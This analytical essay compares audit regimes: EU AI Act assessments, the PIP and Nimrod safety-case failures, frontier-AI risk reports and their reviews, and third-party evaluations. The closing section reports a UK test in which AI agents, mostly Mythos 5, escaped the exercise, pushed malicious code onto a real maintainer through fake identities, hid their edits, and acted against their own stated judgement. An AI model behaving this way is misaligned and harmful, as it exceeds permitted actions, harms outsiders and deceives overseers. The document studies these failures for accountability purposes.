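In 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers of medical devices without warning at least once every three years and check samples of their products. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced visits compulsory, though only once every five years. The inspector must test a sample from production or, in some cases, one bought on the market. For the riskiest devices, which include breast implants, the notified body must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices. This is the invoice check Schmitt had wanted. The Commission is still adjusting the procedure. *EU Implements New Rules On Uniform Procedural Requirements For Notified Body Assessments* (Roy, 2026) describes further rules from May 2026.

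Annex VII of the AI Act adopted only part of this. It lets the notified body access premises and run additional tests, but it doesn't require unannounced visits or anything like the gel count. The stricter rules in device law also apply to AI in a medical device, but not to a face recognition system. The AI Act does improve on the old device directive by allowing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a notified body that breaches certain duties.

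### How a standard's wording can let a weak audit pass

PIP broke the rules, but an auditor can also miss a danger when everyone follows them. Five audits of DNA software could all pass as compliant with the standard ASB 018, and Jin and colleagues traced much of the audits' weakness to the standard's wording. This matters for harmonised standards because a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

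ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of an analyst misjudging how many people's DNA is in a sample. A laboratory can do either with very little testing. The standard also lists the software's performance and the analyst's inputs as separate items. Two laboratories measured the software's errors after entering the true number of people, which an analyst doesn't know in a real case. In a New York audit that used analysts' own estimates, analysts had underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person samples.

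ASB 018 defines validation as testing against "predetermined specifications", but it never requires a laboratory to write any down. Maryland's laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed as expected. All five audits tested accuracy only on single-person samples, which are among the easiest, although simple two-person mixtures are also suitable under the standard. The standard also calls for "sufficient" studies. To test whether repeated runs gave consistent results, one laboratory used a single sample and another used eight.

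The AI Act does better on specifications, because a provider has to define its thresholds before testing. The CV firm can't find a 16% error rate and then set a threshold that allows it. It can still choose a generous threshold in advance, so a useful harmonised standard would have to set minimum tests and specify who must carry them out. Jin and colleagues recommend both, and also that people other than a standard's users help write it.

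Outsiders have trouble following how the European standards are developed. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness, after an inquiry in which the Ombudsman also asked how inclusive the process was. Openness may not be enough, since ASB 018 came out of a process with formal requirements for openness and balance.

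### The case for the EU model

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that the assessment before sale is only part of the system, and that its documents also help public authorities investigate later. If rejected applicants complain about the CV tool, an authority can demand the file and the training data, test the tool, and, if those steps don't settle the question, ask for the source code. The file records the threshold the firm chose and the test results it had, with dates. In New York, by contrast, an outsider often couldn't tell whether an employer used covered software.

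The authority can order the firm to correct the tool or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine most providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to smaller companies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. Losing the whole EU market is probably the bigger threat. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office power to inspect premises, seal records and impose daily penalties. The office is responsible for systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for AI in the largest online platforms.

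The PIP case partly supports this argument, since the regulator found in one inspection what the notified body had missed in eight visits. But the regulator inspected because surgeons could see ruptured implants. Rejected applicants, like the hospital's patients, may never suspect the software, so authorities that wait for complaints could end up like New York's department. They would need to test tools on their own initiative. The Act permits this, but it takes staff and money.

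The Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the first step in assessing AI in the largest platforms. This would apply to a candidate-ranking tool built into LinkedIn, a designated platform. Auditors of these platforms have been weakest on this kind of systemic risk.

### The five signs in the AI Act

The signs can only be read from the rules so far.

| Question | CV tool, assessed by its provider | Face recognition, assessed by a notified body |
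| --- | --- | --- |
| What is checked? | Mostly documents, including the provider's own test results | Documents and data, with new tests if the provider's are inadequate |
| By which criteria? | Thresholds the provider chose | The provider's thresholds, which the body can question |
| Who checks? | The provider | A private body that the provider usually chooses and pays |
| What follows a bad result? | The provider must fix the tool before selling it, but nobody outside need know | The body refuses the certificate |
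| How is the result used? | As a CE mark | As a CE mark with the body's number |

The self-assessed route seems less independent than New York's audits, because no outsider has to see the tool before it is sold. But failure seems to have stronger consequences, because the provider may not legally sell a tool that doesn't meet the requirements.

Notified bodies depend on their clients, a weakness that the PIP case exposed. The Omnibus contains one exception, for systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, though the provider pays. At present this could cover only a small group of biometric systems.

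From December 2027, it will be possible to judge whether the Act's assessments have consequences by counting the certificates that notified bodies refuse and the self-assessed systems that the authorities correct or remove after testing them.

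## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to frontier AI

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, whereas the AI Act has providers work through a list of requirements. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft, among other things, and a British government institute has been adapting them to frontier models since 2024. The method's best-known failure is the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

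### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts, which the hospital's referral system can illustrate. Suppose the hospital receives 200 urgent letters a year, and that staff put 6 of them too low in the queue when they sorted the letters by hand.

| Part | The developer's safety case |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | If a nurse rereads the lowest-ranked letters, the hospital will misplace fewer urgent letters than it did by hand |
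| Evidence | In tests on old letters, the system ranked 5% of the urgent ones too low. In a trial, nurses caught 80% of such letters |
| Argument | The system will misplace 10 of the 200 letters and nurses will catch 8, which leaves 2 |

The argument can fail even if the evidence is accurate. Perhaps the letters in the nurses' trial were clearly written, while the system mostly misplaces vague ones. If nurses catch only 30% of the vague letters, 7 urgent letters stay too low, which is worse than sorting by hand. A critic can find this weak point because the developer had to write down how the two results fit together. Two separate test reports would not have shown how much the argument depends on the 80% figure.

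*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Peter Wilkinson, who worked on the new rules at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, writes in his review *"The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation" by Professor Nancy Leveson* (2011) that fixed rules could not keep up with the technology, and that even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, therefore wanted each operator to work out the dangers of its own platform and a regulator to challenge the result, though he also kept some fixed rules.

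### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had probably overflowed into a bay low in the fuselage and ignited on a pipe heated to about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, the bay had no automatic extinguisher, and all 14 people on board died.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He thought the safety case, written between 2001 and 2005, had been the best opportunity to find these flaws. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried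 out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE's engineers listed the danger of fire from the hot pipe as hazard H73, but they never assessed it properly. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". H73 was in both groups. Many of these hazards had only a vague note recommending further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately hid the number of unfinished hazard assessments from its customer.

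The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It accepted the work and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without reading any of the reports. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the manufacturer had charged several hundred thousand pounds for the work. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part in it, and few of them knew that the safety case existed.

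Haddon-Cave called the safety case a paperwork exercise because almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and so had little reason to worry about an open hazard. Even the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 did not alarm them enough.

BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This was a reasonable claim, because enemy forces nearby had cut short the examination of the wreck. But whatever started the fire, BAE's own files listed the hazards as open.

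The Nimrod case fits Power's thesis closely, but a safety case, unlike a BS 5750 certificate, is supposed to be about the danger itself, and this complicates the comparison. BAE's engineers had recorded the right danger. The failure came afterwards, when three organisations accepted a list of hazards as if somebody had dealt with them.

### What Haddon-Cave proposed

Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process of writing the safety case and ignored its substance. A former railway inspector had described a similar problem to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether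 the safety case was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind their writers to manage risk rather than assume safety. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each would be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger, and would stay in use throughout the aircraft's life. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness.

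Feakins and colleagues write that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Renaming safety cases was probably the least important proposal, since consultants could fill in a risk case just as carelessly. Involving the maintainers could have helped more, because they knew the aircraft's faults. However, Haddon-Cave also found that fuel leaks had been common for so long that they no longer caused alarm. He never wanted to abolish safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them "invaluable" when people used them properly.

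### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the paper that Wilkinson was reviewing, she used "safety case" to mean an argument for why a system is safe. In a mailing-list post headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is, a tendency called confirmation bias, and that reviewers have the same bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

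Leveson prefers fixed rules based on past accidents. A rule that every bay with fuel near a hot pipe must have an extinguisher might have saved XV230, however confident its engineers were. But such rules depend on past accidents, so they help less with a new technology.

Wilkinson accepts that the bias exists but argues that a capable regulator can correct it. He says that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each safety case rigorously, and that Leveson gave them too little attention. Her post contains a partial answer, that the method demands an impractical amount of expertise from regulators. The Nimrod case shows a more basic problem, because QinetiQ was supposed to challenge the safety case independently but didn't read the documents.

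Other defenders want writers to record each reason their argument might be wrong, which they call a "defeater", and how they resolved it. The developer of the referral system would have to write that nurses might miss the same letters as the software, and then test whether they do. A biased writer may still leave out the most damaging doubt, so the method works best if critics can add their own.

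### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this claim. The North Sea data he pointed to can't show whether it is true, because they start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules were introduced. Ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, and major disasters are too rare to compare.

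Wilkinson preferred a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. But the review covered perceived benefits, not accidents, and Wilkinson had helped to build the system under review.

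Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases and work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, but in *Safety Cases* they call the evidence for its value poor. The main study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews. Experiments are difficult because no company wants to pay for two safety processes on the same project, and few companies publish their safety cases. They also point out that a safety case should compete with other uses of the same money, since a hospital could hire another nurse for the cost of a long document.

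### Safety cases for frontier models

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. It planned to sketch them for models more advanced than any that existed, focusing on the risk that people lose control of an AI system. It noted that two developers already had similar ideas in their policies. Anthropic's policy included "affirmative cases" for future models, and Google DeepMind's included safety cases checked by a red team, whose job is to attack the argument.

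AISI describes a procedure in which a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which either returns it with criticism or passes it to the decision-maker. The red team's review is meant to counter confirmation bias, although the writer, the red team and the decision-maker may all work for the same company.

The simplest safety argument for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. For example, a developer might show that a model fails every test of its skill at cyberattacks. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and AISI expected that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument and evidence.

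Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. A traditional safety case begins with the design, whereas the AI versions mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also found an AI safety case that claimed a model posed no risk of new cyberattacks and cited evidence, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They warn that this approach could lead to "paper safety", the phrase Haddon-Cave used about the Nimrod.

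Their comparison with aircraft has limits, because nobody designs a model's behaviour part by part as an engineer designs an engine. Tests of the finished model therefore matter more, though a developer can still choose which dangerous material to leave out of its training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence of risk throughout development.

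### System cards and risk reports

Developers already publish some of this evidence. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, testing and safeguards. A risk report goes further and presents an argument about how dangerous a company's models are. Anthropic tried the format in 2025 with a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative.

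In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They avoided the term "safety case" because they were estimating the existing risk and did not claim that it met a level fixed in advance. Haddon-Cave had preferred the term "risk case" for a similar reason.

An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both reviewed the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts with and without redactions. Both reviewers accepted the estimate of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. According to Bowman and colleagues, writing the report and working with the reviewers led Anthropic to revise its account of the dangers substantially, and supported changes to training meant to make a model's written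 reasoning a more accurate guide to what the model does. This is Anthropic's own account, but changing how a model is trained goes further than rewording a document.

### One report and what its reviewer disputed

Anthropic published a much broader Risk Report in February 2026. One section covered the danger that a model could automate research and development (R&D), including research on AI itself. Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating this work, and that the risk of a catastrophe was therefore very low. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's relevant tests that the results could no longer rule out the danger, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

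For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR received an internal review of the report, the survey questions and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research. It already had five passages missing from the public version of the sabotage report, and answers to more than two dozen questions, from its earlier review on sabotage by the same model. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with survey respondents.

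The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 people did not at first choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that contacting only the people with alarming answers could bias the results towards reassurance, though it saw no sign of strong pressure.

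The wording of the survey was a larger problem. The lowest probability on offer was "<50%", so 16 people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have produced a unanimous "unlikely". The survey's introduction said that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question covered abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people estimate such things well, because its own experiments had shown that developers' reports about AI and their work can be unreliable.

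METR also disputed the argument itself. It said a model could speed up AI research enormously without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while humans chose the research direction. It also objected that Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without arguing why AI research would be automated first.

The review had a small effect on the report. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. It therefore dropped two criticisms from an updated review but kept its objections to the survey and the argument. METR published both versions in May 2026.

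METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but METR considered the evidence Anthropic had offered for it inadequate.

### The August report

Anthropic's next Risk Report was 186 pages long. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reported on the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

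Outside reviewers had very different access to the evidence behind Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

METR saw extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

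The public could check less of this second review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers speed up. That is a serious concern, especially in a report about the danger of faster AI research, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR was at least free to publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

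### What recurs from the Nimrod

The clearest similarity is the argument from experience. The Nimrod's engineers trusted 30 years of flying, and METR relied partly on months of public use. METR's argument is stronger, because a model that automated a field of research would probably attract attention, while a fuel pipe can lie next to a hot duct for decades without anyone outside noticing. The argument would be weaker for a model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do harm.

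A survey about abilities "we don't expect to see" also resembles an engineer's assumption that the aircraft is safe anyway. The timing is similar, since METR finished its reviews after the public had begun using the models. Few people will read 186 pages, which is much longer than the short documents Haddon-Cave wanted.

Other parts of the Nimrod failure have not recurred in Anthropic's case. Its own staff write its reports, as Haddon-Cave would have liked, although they also have reasons to protect their employer. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its safeguards, whereas BAE hid its open hazards. METR read the documents, asked for more and published its disagreements, while QinetiQ approved reports it hadn't read.

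Haddon-Cave also blamed the Nimrod's loss on an organisation preoccupied with cuts and targets, and reviewing documents can't reveal much about that. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his complaint that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told NPR that the culture was "broken" (Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that learning by trial and error guarantees failures, which grow as the systems become more capable.

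OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson is one former employee, but he knew the reports unusually well. If he is right, a company can publish a careful safety report with every launch and still launch too fast, which would be decoupling in Power's sense.

### The five signs in safety cases

A safety case gives the auditor something better to check than a management certificate does, because it is about the hazard itself. But describing a hazard doesn't test it. METR could compare Anthropic's claims about R&D with its own tests of the models, while its misalignment reviewers had only the report.

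Developers choose their own criteria and can change them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to build them, but now covers AI that can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic reported that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but a threshold gives poor warning of danger if developers move it as models approach it.

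METR depends on Anthropic for access, and for several reviews it accepted Anthropic's right to veto publication. Even so, it has published unwelcome findings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now has a section on how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the risk reports, but had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

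The process for AI is weakest after a bad review. The offshore regulator can reject an operator's safety case, but METR can't stop a release. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive if it became less confident about the model's limits, but a longer report doesn't make a model safer. The training changes after the 2025 pilot are better evidence that a review can reduce the danger.

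Anthropic published both reviews beside the report and acknowledged that they had found weaknesses, so it did not use that pilot simply to gain credibility. The November 2026 assessment is harder for a reader to judge, because most of the evidence behind METR's published conclusion is not public.

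## Outside tests of frontier models and what developers did with the findings

METR's reviews of risk reports start from an argument written by the developer. In other outside tests, an evaluator gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and records what it does. Power complained that auditors check an organisation's controls rather than the danger itself, which these evaluators test directly. This approach is weakest after the test, when somebody has to act on the findings.

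### Who tests, and on what terms

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed outside bodies that had tested models before release. Some are government institutes and the rest are private organisations.

| Tester | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Skill at cyberattacks and at biological and chemical weapons work; ways around safeguards |
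| US government testing centre | Much the same dangers, and the safeguards against them |
| METR | Automating AI research, copying itself without permission, sabotage |
| Apollo Research | Covert and deceptive actions |
| SecureBio | Biological risks |
| Pattern Labs | Finding and exploiting software flaws, evading detection |

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders, and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside bodies appear in one developer's cards after another, and developers fund some of them. Most of the other money comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose.

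Outside tests have mostly been voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", which in practice has left the decision to the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

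What an evaluator can find depends heavily on access. Someone who only sends questions through the public service can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. The UK institute can switch the filters off, and for some tests it reads the model's full written reasoning. Time also matters more than it used to. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and just asked them questions. But an agent can work on one task for more than a day, and someone then has to read what it did.

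Publication terms vary too. The Future of Life Institute found one arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text, and another in which the company wrote its own summary of the evaluator's main findings.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In 2026 some developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies, with access to staff and internal documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the practice and its terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report, and METR did not need their approval to publish. But METR removed some supporting context from the report without marking each omission, so readers can't tell which passages rely on omitted evidence.

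Some agreements could include an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication. This may persuade a nervous company to take part, but it also lets the company suppress a bad result and still truthfully announce that a review took place. The paper argues that guaranteed publication matters more than longer reports.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow down improvements to their models and let embedded evaluators verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered evaluators at Anthropic the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

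Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game". This goes too far, because some redactions are reasonable, such as removing working instructions for a cyberattack. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards raised a more practical objection, that redactions will be a political and commercial matter. A company can call almost anything proprietary, and the proposal as Krywko reports it doesn't name an outsider who would settle disputes.

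Chiodo and Edwards also worried about friendship. Evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise its staff, and Edwards called the plan a recipe for "cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He is probably right on both points, which makes the problem difficult, because evaluators learn most from staff by spending time with them, and that is also how they become friends.

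METR agreed to investigate four security incidents at Anthropic on generous terms. Anthropic gave METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The investigation initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic promised as much time as METR considers necessary, although formally both sides must agree to an extension.

### The argument over whom to trust

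By September 2026 the White House wanted the industry to police itself, and several groups were competing to become its auditors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to the evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about an AI catastrophe.

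METR drew much of this criticism after investigating an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

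The replies cover money and the order of events, but the personal ties remain, and a financial auditor married to a client's future director would normally expect questions. Still, the two complaints imply opposite errors, since someone with friends at a lab might go easy on it and someone who expects a catastrophe might exaggerate a danger. Neither complaint includes an example of a finding that METR got wrong, and METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it doesn't go easy on the lab.

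The alternative evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance and neglect other important properties. He may be right, but his company sells evaluations. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would make competitors the reviewers.

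A government tester isn't automatically independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the American testing centre, a division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government has also kept most of its framework for evaluating models secret. In September, Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that almost nobody knew the framework's contents, even after officials released 132 pages of records to the group Protect Democracy.

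Some critics concerned with AI safety object to evaluations altogether. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that they shift the burden of proof away from AI companies. Without evaluations, a company would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Once they become the norm, outsiders have to show that the model is dangerous, with limited time and access, and the company can treat their failure to do so as permission to release it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

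The argument rests on the assumption that companies would bear the burden of proof if evaluators went away, but no general rule made them bear it before evaluators arrived. The argument still provides a useful test, which is whether developers act when outsiders show that a model is dangerous. Developers ought to do at least that if outsiders have accepted the burden of showing danger.

### How often developers answered

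In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often this happens. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in steps.

| Step | Number |
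| --- | --- |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, with a documented company response | 25 |
| Of those 179, without one | 154 (86%) |

The researchers counted a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned a model or developer they could identify, and might pose a credible safety hazard according to developers' own public safety frameworks. Using the companies' own definition of danger makes the study harder to dismiss. The researchers also set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

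To count as having responded, a company had to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk. Thanking the evaluator and promising to keep improving safeguards would not have counted, nor would fixing the fault without saying so publicly.

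That strictness is the study's main limitation, because developers may act on a finding without documenting it. A developer may fix a fault before release and never mention who found it. It may also not disclose a new filter because a description would help people get around it. Nobody knows how common these undisclosed fixes are. If developers had made them for 65 of the 154 unanswered findings, they would have acted on 90 of 179, or just over half. If they had made none, the figure would be 14%. The public record is consistent with both figures, and New York's missing bias audits present the same difficulty.

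Other biases are harder to estimate. The 449 reports don't include findings that a developer kept out of print, which may include some of the worst ones, or some that the developer fixed in return for silence. A documented mitigation may also fail to work. Casper had a stake in the subject because he co-wrote Charnock and colleagues' paper on access, but the counts don't depend on his views about access.

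Still, the 86% matters even if every unannounced repair was excellent. An evaluator who doesn't know what the developer changed can't test whether the change worked, and other developers can't copy it. For most of these findings, Power was literally right that an audit's success or failure never becomes a public fact.

Governments did little more with the results. The researchers could document some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

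The study also compared evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommended borrowing formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up for AI. A restaurant inspector, for example, needs a right to enter the kitchen. If she finds a broken fridge, the owner needs a deadline for responding, and someone has to repair it. She then has to measure the fridge's temperature, and somebody should come back in six months. An AI evaluator can often get access if the developer agrees, but usually has no power over the later steps.

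Brundage and colleagues make a similar comparison and conclude that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. These comparisons set a fair standard for accountability, but they don't show that the same rules would work equally well for AI. For example, evaluators have no numerical standard for deception like the fridge temperature a food inspector checks.

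### An incident that drew a response

The UK AI Security Institute found its best-known adverse result by accident. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking AI agents to break into them and retrieve a protected piece of data. The test consisted of 122 runs across seven models. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capability.

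On July 28 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

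UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, listed 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute admitted that it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But the institute pointed out that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed, so its mistakes don't explain all of the misbehaviour.

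One explanation favourable to the model was that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They condensed the original run, up to the moment before the attack, into a summary, as agents do during long tasks. They added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it direct questions.

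With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with sixteen it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. A simpler question about whether the maintainer was real produced a clear gap between answers and actions in only three models.

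This may be the investigation's most important result for an auditor, because an evaluator who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have been reassured. A model can answer questions about its limits correctly and still act differently, just as a factory may not follow its own quality manual.

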